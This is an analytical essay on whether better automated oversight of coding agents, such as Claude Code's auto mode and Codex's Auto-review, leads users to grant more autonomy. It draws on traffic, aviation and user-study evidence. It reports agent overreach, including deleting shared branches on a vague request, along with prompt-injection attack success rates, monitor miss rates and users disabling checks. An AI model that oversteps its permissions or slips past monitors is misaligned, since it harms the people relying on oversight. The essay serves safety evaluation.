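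Users notice some improvements to an agent's oversight and not others. Claude Code users could hardly miss auto mode, which Anthropic announced and gave its own name and setting, but they could easily miss the later work that strengthened the monitor against Apollo Research's attacks. If Hedlund is right, users should widen an agent's permissions much more when a monitor is introduced than when it is improved without their noticing, and the unnoticed improvements should keep more of their benefit.

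The second condition depends on what people feel, which can differ from the real danger. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% because drivers felt at risk and took more care, but claims were back to normal after six weeks. Someone who turns on an automated reviewer notices at once that the approval prompts stop, and notices whenever the reviewer blocks something harmless, but may never learn of a dangerous action that it let through. Users may therefore respond to how seldom the reviewer interrupts them rather than to how much it catches. If so, a reviewer that only became more lenient would seem better to them.

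Agent users have a motive to give agents more autonomy. Every approval prompt would have delayed Zhou's overnight run at Nuro. The motive weakens when users have no more work to hand over, as in Trammell's capped model.

The factor that varies most is people's freedom to change how much autonomy they give an agent. A programmer working alone can choose any permission mode at any time, while Nuro's engineers could not. In a company like Nuro, the security and legal staff are the people to watch, because a better monitor leads to wider permissions only if they find it convincing.

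### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

Aviation regulators have deliberately widened permissions as equipment became more reliable. If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails, the pilots must reach an airport using the other engine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane limitations* (2011) therefore bars US airlines from flying these aircraft on routes that go more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at single-engine speed in still air, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) dates the 60-minute rule to 1953. The FAA made 120-minute approvals possible in 1985 and 180-minute approvals possible in 1988, and in 2000 it allowed 207 minutes for the Boeing 777.

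To qualify under the FAA's *Appendix K*, the world fleet of a given aircraft and engine combination must normally have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours in service. For approval up to 120 minutes, the fleet's average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months must be no more than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 20,000. Defense Daily reports that approval for 180 minutes requires a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 and that the fleet had achieved about 0.01.

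To estimate how much these limits matter, suppose each engine shuts down r times per hour, the flight lasts T hours and the diversion takes D hours. The chance that either engine shuts down is about 2rT, and the chance that the other then shuts down during the diversion is about rD, so the chance of losing both is about 2r²TD. The table applies this formula to an eight-hour flight, assuming that the engines fail independently and that the first shutdown always happens at the farthest point from an airport.

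| Diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of one shutdown per flight | Chance of losing both engines per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 8.3 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 52 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 208 million |

Raising the limit from 120 to 180 minutes with the same engines would increase the risk by half. Because regulators also demanded a lower shutdown rate, the risk at the limit fell by about three quarters. The improvement in the engines more than offset the extra distance, whereas nobody checked that better brakes would offset the way Munich's taxi drivers used them. The rules do not limit the number of flights, however, so the total risk could still rise if traffic grew enough.

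*Appendix P to Part 121* (CustomsMobile) also requires airlines to monitor engine reliability after they get approval, and to act if shutdowns reach specified rates. They must report a shutdown, or a diversion caused by a fault, within 96 hours, according to the regulations as reproduced by FARAIM. If an airline with approval for up to 120 minutes exceeds 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it must review its whole operation for systematic errors and for causes that could affect several engines. Manufacturers must issue service information to keep the world fleet within the limit. A high shutdown rate thus leads to an investigation and repairs, rather than an automatic return to the 60-minute rule.

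### From drivers and airlines to agents

A driver who follows too closely may die in a crash, and a racing driver who misjudges a gap may wreck his own car. Someone who gives an agent too much access often loses much less, because the damage falls on an employer, on customers or on people whose data the agent can reach. This does not necessarily make risk compensation stronger. People who never worried about the damage had little caution to relax, so better oversight may hardly change what they do. Security staff who have to answer for an incident have held back more, and may respond more to better oversight. When permissions do widen, the harm may fall on people who did not make the decision, as it did on the pit crews in Pope and Tollison's races.

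Agent users also have more room to respond than drivers do. A driver can go somewhat faster or brake somewhat later, but can drive only one car. One person can run several agents at once, and a company can give agents to its whole staff. Even if people respond to better oversight for the same reasons as drivers, exposure could grow many times over, so the modest percentages measured in driving may understate the possible increase.

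The aviation rules are a better example for a company that wants to widen permissions safely, because they require evidence at each step and continued monitoring afterwards. The numbers in those rules are harder to apply to AI agents. Engine failures aren't deliberate, while an attacker who finds a command that the monitor misses can use it repeatedly. An agent and its monitor may also fail in the same cases, especially if they run on similar models. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were two independent engines would then make the pair look much safer than it is. Airlines can build up years of experience with one type of engine, but a coding agent may get a new model every few months, and its record with the old model may no longer apply.

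## Experiments on delegation, trust and review

Airline regulators could relax their limits because they had years of data on engine failures. Nobody has comparable data on how people respond when oversight of an agent improves, but experiments have tested parts of the process. Better oversight widens permissions only if people come to believe the agent is safer to use and therefore delegate more to it. Whether they end up safer depends partly on how well they were checking the agent before.

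### How much people catch

The largest experiment tested how well people check commands before approving them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%.

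The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that the reviewer allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, so some commands apparently fool both people and models.

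The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's performance did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Readers have good reason to doubt the exact figures. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results to justify making it the default. And the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. But even if working developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would miss more than half.

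People judge an agent's requests better when the approval prompt shows them what they need to know. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

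Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The figure was 43% for those who also saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5% for those who saw the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps as well. It was 24% for those who used a fourth display, which contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. With only 20 people per display, its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. All four groups had more reason to be suspicious than a developer who sees one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

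With the better display, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. At that rate, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. The extra time could give users another reason to turn human review off. An automated reviewer both improves checking and saves time, so it is hard to tell which benefit persuades people to use it.

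### What happens to the people who review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. People who approve a long series of routine actions stop reading closely. Because they watch instead of doing the work themselves, they lose track of what the agent is doing, and in time they may lose the skills they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine does more.

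Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. This is a hypothesis, and some of their evidence on lost skills comes from self-reports and a study of essay writing. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works.

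If they are right, people will find it hard to take back autonomy safely. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks. By then something may well be going wrong, and the person who has to decide has not been following the session. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to check whether the reviewers notice. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a single round of planted errors, and a company could repeat it on its own staff.

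### From belief to delegation

Better oversight can change what people delegate to an AI only if it changes what they believe about the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this link between belief and delegation, with 240 American adults. Each person did ten items each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, and chose for each item whether to answer it or let the AI answer. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% in the three tasks and revealed the correct answer after each item.

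People delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, with roughly 17% to 20% higher odds of delegating for a 10-percentage-point increase in believed accuracy. People who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so other differences between people may explain part of the association.

The participants changed their beliefs too slowly. In the statistical ideal that the researchers used for comparison, each answer should change a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy by

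(f − m)/(n + t)

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the ideal estimate before that answer, t is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one, and n measures how firmly the person held the initial belief. If m is 0.5 and n is 9, a correct first answer should raise the estimate by 0.5/10, or 5 percentage points. On average, participants moved about half as far as the formula prescribes.

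They also carried beliefs between unrelated tasks. Someone who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. A user who has watched an agent edit files well might therefore trust it too readily with payments.

Slow learning would produce the delay that Trammell expected between a safety improvement and people's response to it. It would also make people slow to withdraw permissions when oversight gets worse. These participants saw the correct answer every time, but agent users often never find out what a monitor missed, so they may learn even more slowly.

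Trust does not always lead people to give up control. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 engineering students seven short videos each, with answers to questions about the videos. The students believed the answers came from an AI. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said how they would use the AI on a similar task. They chose to use it and verify the result in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in only 12.2%.

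Students rarely delegated fully unless their trust was nearly complete. They did so in 3 of the 175 trials where they rated their trust at 2 or below, 18 of the 153 where they rated it at 3, and 27 of the 64 where they rated it at 4. If agent users behave similarly, a modest improvement in oversight may lead only the few who were already close to full trust to delegate much more. But the students were describing a future task, so they could choose to verify without ever having to do the checking. Claude Code users do have to check, and they accept nearly every prompt.

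Half the students also saw an editable diagram of what happened in the video, which let them inspect the basis for the answer. They were more willing to delegate than the other students, even after accounting for trust, but their delegation did not match their trust any more closely. This is some of the most direct evidence that making an AI easier to check leads people to delegate more to it, but it is very weak because the groups were small, assignment was not fully random and the estimate is extremely imprecise.

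Chiatti and colleagues also found that students became more willing to delegate from one video to the next, although their trust did not rise in the same way. People may therefore give an AI more autonomy out of habit or fatigue, without thinking it is any safer.

### Which actions people hand over

People say they want different amounts of control over different actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average rating was 4.65 out of 5 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks.

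The lowest rating went to the task with the highest stakes, in which the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The agent only gave advice in that task, and the student could still check it. In the email task, the message went out without a preview and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people most want control over actions that are irreversible and visible to others, but one email task is not enough to tell which of those features matters more.

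The students also agreed strongly, at 4.45 out of 5, that they would use the agent in future with the right safeguards. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. These answers fit the idea that better oversight leads to wider use. However, it is easy to agree with a statement about the "right" safeguards, and the students did not say how much more they would let the agent do.

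People may not act on these preferences. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a system for managing posts and users. Fifty of them could do the work themselves or ask an AI assistant. These students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for both deletions and lookups, and 0.25 for changes to records. The differences between task types were not statistically significant.

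Differences between people accounted for about half the variation in use of the assistant. Even telling one group to rely on the assistant as much as possible raised their use of it only modestly. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because counting messages is not a way to tell careful use from careless use. The students were also deleting records in a system built for the experiment, which probably worried them less than emailing a professor.

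*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested letting people set permissions by type of action. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

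The people who wrote rules were reluctant to give permission in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. But when the agent asked, they often said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer.

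Risk compensation is one possible explanation, since people who have written their own rules may feel protected and examine each request less closely. But the three designs differed in several ways, so Yan could not isolate the cause. The result also shows that permission settings alone are a poor measure of autonomy, because someone who chooses "ask" for everything may still approve almost anything the agent proposes.

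### What people do when the danger falls

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies in a technological race and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it also raised the chance that the player would win the race and then lose all the money earned in it. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

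| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were unsafe | Approximate risk to a winner with the average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

The preregistered comparison, between maximums of 60% and 90%, found no effect. Players did take more risks when the maximum was 10%, but this cancelled very little of the benefit. Lowering the maximum from 60% to 10% would have cut a winner's risk from about 33.5% to 5.6% if behaviour had stayed the same, and with the extra unsafe choices it fell to 6.4%. The researchers added the 10% version later and ran it on different dates with a different mix of nationalities, so even this small increase in risk-taking may have another cause.

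Players also had little room to respond more strongly, because they already chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. They could not have doubled their use of it, let alone increased it enough to cancel a sixfold reduction in danger. Agent users have far more room to respond. The rival's behaviour affected players' choices more than the level of risk did. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, so a company might widen its agents' permissions because a competitor had, regardless of how well its own monitor worked.

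Some safety tools may make people more careful. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns people about risks such as overconfidence and flattery while they use a chatbot. Of 45 users, 38 said they had become more cautious while still finding AI useful. This result is self-reported and comes from people using a chatbot, not an agent. But a monitor that shows users every dangerous action it blocks might also make them more careful, while one that blocks them silently might make the agent seem safer than it is.

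### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly varied whether or how well an agent is overseen and then measured the permissions people grant it. Yan came closest by comparing kinds of oversight, but every participant supervised the same 18 actions, so nobody could respond by giving the agent more to do.

A company that makes coding agents could run the missing trial when it next improves its monitor. It could upgrade some teams at once and others several months later, in random order, so that no team gets a worse monitor than it already has. Within each group, it could tell half the teams the monitor's measured miss rate but not the other half. If only the teams that knew the figure gave their agents more permissions, the company would know that the information mattered. If the other teams did so too, people would probably be learning from experience.

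The old and new monitors should block harmless actions equally often, because otherwise users might respond to fewer interruptions rather than to greater safety. Another group could get a monitor that interrupts less but catches no more harmful actions, to measure that response separately. Everyone should have the same model, tools and default settings. The company should also record what each team does for some weeks before the experiment, because people differ a lot in how readily they delegate.

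The trial would need to measure more than the permission mode, because users might leave the mode alone but start more agents, connect more accounts or assign more important work. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording how much of a task people hand over, how they check it and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. The company could add harmless decoys to see how many dangerous actions get past both the monitor and the user.

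Suppose agents attempt 10 dangerous actions a month and the old monitor misses 20% of them, so 2 get through. A new monitor that misses 10% would let 1 through if nothing else changed. If users respond by giving agents enough extra work to raise the attempts to 15, then 1.5 get through, which cancels half the gain. The company would also have to weigh each action by the damage it could do.

Such a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who let an agent work without approvals. It would need more if it assigned whole teams rather than individuals, because teammates tend to behave alike. It would also have to last for months, since people may take that long to respond.

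To find out whether people take autonomy back from agents, the researchers would have to weaken or remove the monitor for some participants and tell them. They could do this safely on disposable copies of real projects, although people might then be less careful than usual. In companies where security staff set the limits, the researchers could run a cheaper experiment by showing those staff the same agent with randomly chosen monitor test results and asking which permissions they would approve.

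## Coding tools that replaced approval prompts with automated review

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that replaced most of their coding agents' approval prompts with an automated reviewer. Both did this partly so that agents could work longer without a person, so the connection between the new oversight and the extra autonomy was deliberate. It is less clear how much safer users became, because that depends on how they worked before.

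### From optional feature to default

Until March 2026, Claude Code users who were tired of approving commands could set up a sandbox or turn on bypass mode. Anthropic was dissatisfied with both options. A sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep because users have to configure each new capability. Bypass mode gives no protection, though it needs no upkeep. On 24 March, the company released auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers, presenting it as a safer alternative to bypass mode for long-running work.

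Codex users similarly had to choose between the default mode, which stopped for approval whenever Codex needed to do something outside its sandbox, and Full Access mode, which removed those limits. OpenAI released Auto-review in late April as a third option, partly because users were already getting around the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found, for example, a settings file that always allowed a command for starting Codex with its checks turned off.

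Anthropic made auto mode generally available on 10 July. On 7 August it stopped charging customers on its individual and Team plans for the reviewer's computing costs, and a week later it made auto mode the default for new sessions on those plans. Any increase in use that month could therefore be due to the lower price or the new default rather than to greater trust in the reviewer.

The August default left out Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through a cloud provider. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that an update in late September extended it to every plan and provider, so researchers who want to compare customers with and without the new default have only about six weeks of data. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

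On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again starting with individual and Team customers. It posted the news at the top of its August article and noted that the article's safety data are specific to Claude Code. Anthropic says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the article gives no error rates for the other apps. Anthropic has therefore extended the default beyond the product its published evidence covers, and a safety case for the other apps would need separate evidence.

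### What the reviewers decide

Both tools let routine actions through, send riskier ones to a second AI model, and expect the agent to carry on after a refusal.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading files, editing most files in the project folder, and actions that the user's narrower rules already allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
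| Goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder | Commands, network requests and file edits that need to go outside the sandbox, and visits to new websites |
| After one refusal | The agent looks for another way, and the user can retry the action with manual approval | The agent must find a safer way or ask the user, who can approve one retry that the reviewer checks again |
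| After repeated refusals | Manual prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The reviewer has to judge what the user meant as well as what a command does. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (working copies of the code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Auto mode blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user wants them. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

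OpenAI's automated reviewer lets Codex use many of its existing permissions without waiting for a person, which gives it more autonomy but no new permissions. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say that it "expands what Codex can do without human intervention".

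Apart from replacing approvals, auto mode also increases autonomy by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, according to the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Someone who measured only how long agents run between interruptions would attribute the effect of this instruction to the reviewer. The same documentation describes a new button on the manual approval prompt for shell commands that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, so users can grant more autonomy when the prompts are most likely to annoy them.

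### Permissions that widened along with the reviewer

In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, its documentation did not list isolation as a requirement, though it said that a sandbox or container would add protection. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer between those dates. We would expect this sequence if better oversight leads to wider permissions, but Anthropic does not say that it changed its advice because the reviewer had improved.

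Anthropic has also loosened auto mode's rules on pushing code, which means sending the agent's work to the shared copy of a project, where colleagues may build on it. Early versions blocked any direct push to the project's main branch. An update in the summer allowed routine ones, and a later update allowed pushes to almost any branch. The later update also extended a more precise safeguard, a check on what the pushes contain, from the main branch to all branches. If the check works well, agents can do more useful work with little loss of safety.

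Most of the other changes made auto mode stricter. Newer versions block an agent from merging code that no person has approved, deleting a test that guards a security feature, or launching another agent with neither approvals nor a sandbox. But the number of rules is a poor measure of how much freedom agents have. Coding agents push code constantly and probably seldom try to launch unsupervised agents, so one relaxed rule about pushing may matter more than several new prohibitions.

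Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code handles scripted runs, in which there is nobody to ask for approval. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run after repeated blocks. By September, it skipped the blocked action and continued. According to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), since 4 December scripted runs finish with an error if auto mode could not check an action, unless the user restores the old behaviour.

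### How often the reviewers are wrong

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action first and errs toward blocking. Any action it flags goes to a second stage, where the model reasons about the action before deciding whether to allow it. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test at launch | Filter alone | Both stages |
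|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The filter alone misses fewer dangerous actions than both stages together, but it would make long runs impractical because manual prompts return after 20 blocks in a session. If these rates held, an agent doing only harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 actions with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. However, the two stages together miss about three times as many attempts to leak data as the filter alone. They also missed more of the 52 real cases, though that sample is too small to measure the increase well.

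Anthropic therefore gave up some potential protection so that agents could run for longer. Its best defence is that people who are interrupted too often switch to bypass mode, which has no reviewer. That is plausible, given how many sessions already started in that mode, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many false alarms users will tolerate. If they would accept a few more, a stricter reviewer would be safer.

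In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewer allowed an action it should have blocked, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In August, Anthropic published lower miss rates: 11% on the commands shown to its testers and 7% on Apollo Research's attacks. These rates come from different tests, so they do not show that the 17% miss rate has fallen. Apollo's work does show some improvement. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

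OpenAI tested its reviewer mainly on synthetic cases because its staff's sessions contained too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as transferring data or weakening security when the user had not intended it. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions in three categories: running malicious code, stealing secrets and uploading data. That figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though they say most of the additional misses were not very serious. They do not report how many cases they used, so the precision of these percentages is unknown. They also do not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, which was tested on real cases of overreach.

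Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested the two products on the same attacks, running each of 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against Codex in Full Access mode, which has no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. Against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which also has no reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded on average, and none succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. Claude itself resisted nearly all attacks of this kind, which left very little for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which may do better.

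### Three interruptions instead of 720

OpenAI illustrates Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents at the company. The sandbox permitted 9,280, which ran without review. The other 720 needed to go outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

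Three interruptions instead of 720 is a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's general figure of about 200. The reduction would have been about 100-fold if Codex had stopped after every refusal, so its ability to find another way after a refusal contributes a good deal to its autonomy. The sandbox contributes even more, since 93% of the actions would have run without approval in manual mode too.

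The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, but a rough estimate is possible. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer catches 90.3% of real dangerous requests, the same share it caught of synthetic overreach, then there were about 7.75 dangerous requests and the reviewer approved about 0.75 of them. If some of the refusals were false alarms, both numbers would be lower. At the same rates, the reviewer would approve about 1.5 dangerous requests over 20,000 agent actions, so the total depends as much on how heavily people use the agent as on the reviewer's accuracy.

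By the end of April, Auto-review sessions made up most of the Codex desktop app's use inside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues say that this growing share made the company more confident about offering the mode widely. The growth is good evidence that the reviewer doesn't annoy people, but weak evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would be at least as popular.

### Harm in flagged sessions

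Before it changed the default, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0, for something easily reversed such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action, so Anthropic could separate the agent's overreach from harm users requested.

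Serious unintended harm, graded 7 or higher, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Deleting rows from a production database would get a 7. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and the system flagged 1% of the manual ones. Of those 100 sessions, 6.3 on average would involve serious harm. The number for auto mode would be 2.4 if the system also flagged 1% of those sessions, but about the same as for manual mode if it flagged 2.6%.

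The system could easily flag one mode more than the other. Agents run for longer in auto mode, so each session has more chances to be flagged. And if the system flags attempts as well as completed actions, each dangerous action that auto mode blocks could add a harmless session to the flagged group, which would lower auto mode's percentage without improving safety.

People also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have more often involved production systems, where it is easier to cause serious harm. This would also make auto mode look safer than it is. Longer sessions have the opposite effect, because an agent that does more has more opportunities to cause harm. Auto mode was still a research preview in May and June, so the comparison covers people who had decided to try it and is weak evidence about those who got it by default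 in August.

The result is still somewhat reassuring, because for auto mode to be twice as harmful per session as manual approval, the safety system would have to flag auto mode sessions more than five times as often. But a per-session rate doesn't account for growth in the number of sessions. To know whether total harm fell, Anthropic would need to compare all serious incidents with the total work done in each mode, before and after people switched.

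### A quarter more pull requests

The closest thing to a published measure of that growth is Anthropic's statement that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a shared project).

Developers who write the most code see the most approval prompts, so they have the most to gain from auto mode and are likely to adopt it first. They would ship more pull requests than their colleagues even if auto mode had no effect. Comparing the same developers before and after they switched would remove that difference, but any better model released in the meantime would also affect the result. The August default offers a cleaner comparison, because many people began using auto mode that week without choosing to.

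Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of exposure. An agent left alone overnight might try many approaches and produce one pull request, so actions can increase faster than pull requests. But autonomy can rise a great deal without increasing exposure if agents do the same work as before with fewer stops.

If auto mode raised exposure by the full 25%, the increase would cancel only part of a large safety gain. For example, a reviewer that halved the risk per action would still reduce total risk by 37.5% (0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625). The increase in exposure could be smaller, since the 25% probably overstates auto mode's effect on pull requests. It could also be larger if people now give their agents riskier work, which a count of pull requests would not measure.

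### Safer than what?

Both companies say automated review makes users safer, because it replaces prompts that people approve without reading and gives them a reason not to turn off the checks altogether. They also say it lets agents do more. According to Anthropic, auto mode makes it more practical to leave a model running for hours on a large task. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review has made OpenAI more confident about long tasks that nobody is watching. "You can now run Claude and actually walk away," said one user, Sid Chaudhary, head of product at Intempt, in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode*.

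The companies see the automated reviewer as replacing oversight that had already failed. A sceptic could reply that it replaces a person who might have stopped the agent, and that the agent then gets more to do. Each account is true of some users. The table compares four kinds of user, assuming the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions, as it did in Anthropic's study of paid testers.

| How the user worked before | Dangerous actions let through before | With automated review | Growth in exposure that would cancel the gain | Autonomy gained |
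|---|---|---|---|---|
| In bypass mode | 100% | 11% | About 9 times | None |
| Approving as carelessly as the testers | 86% | 11% | About 8 times | A lot |
| Catching half of dangerous actions | 50% | 11% | About 4.5 times | A lot |
| Catching 95% of dangerous actions | 5% | 11% | None, because risk more than doubles at once | A lot |

If the miss rate is 17%, as it was on real cases at launch, the first three growth figures fall to about 6, 5 and 3. Bypass users gain the most safety, and they already had all the autonomy that auto mode could give them. Careful approvers lose safety even if they give the agent no extra work. For everyone in between, using the agent more reduces the safety gain, but their exposure would have to grow several times over to cancel it.

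Between March and August, Anthropic changed the baseline it compared auto mode with. At launch, it said auto mode was for people who were bypassing permissions, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble. By August, it was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a fair test for a default, because the new default mainly affected people who approved actions by hand. Anyone who had set bypass mode as their default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. The change therefore did least for bypass users, who had the most to gain in safety, and gave more autonomy to the agents of people who had never asked for it. Jeroen Vonk, who had moved all his own work to auto mode by June, objects in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought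 about it".

Many users in manual mode had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. They were more like users who bypassed approval prompts than users who carefully reviewed each command. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so for these users it checks commands that nobody was checking before.

OpenAI (2026) describes a configuration for its own staff that requires Codex to stay in its sandbox, which rules out Full Access. The alternative to Auto-review is then manual approval, so turning on the reviewer clearly increases Codex's autonomy. OpenAI combines the reviewer with other controls. Codex can reach approved websites freely but needs permission for unfamiliar ones, and rules can block particular dangerous commands. When a security alert involves Codex, an AI system examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Companies that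 adopt the reviewer without these controls can't assume it will be as safe.

Careful approvers may be rare, but they may also look after the most important systems. Suppose that of every 100 dangerous actions, 25 come from agents in bypass mode, 70 from agents whose users approve as carelessly as the testers, and 5 from agents whose users catch 95%. Automated review would cut the number that get through from about 86 to 11. But total expected damage would rise, even with no increase in use, if each dangerous action in the careful group did more than about 250 times as much damage as one in the other groups. Wiping a company's main database could easily be that much worse than losing an afternoon's work. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

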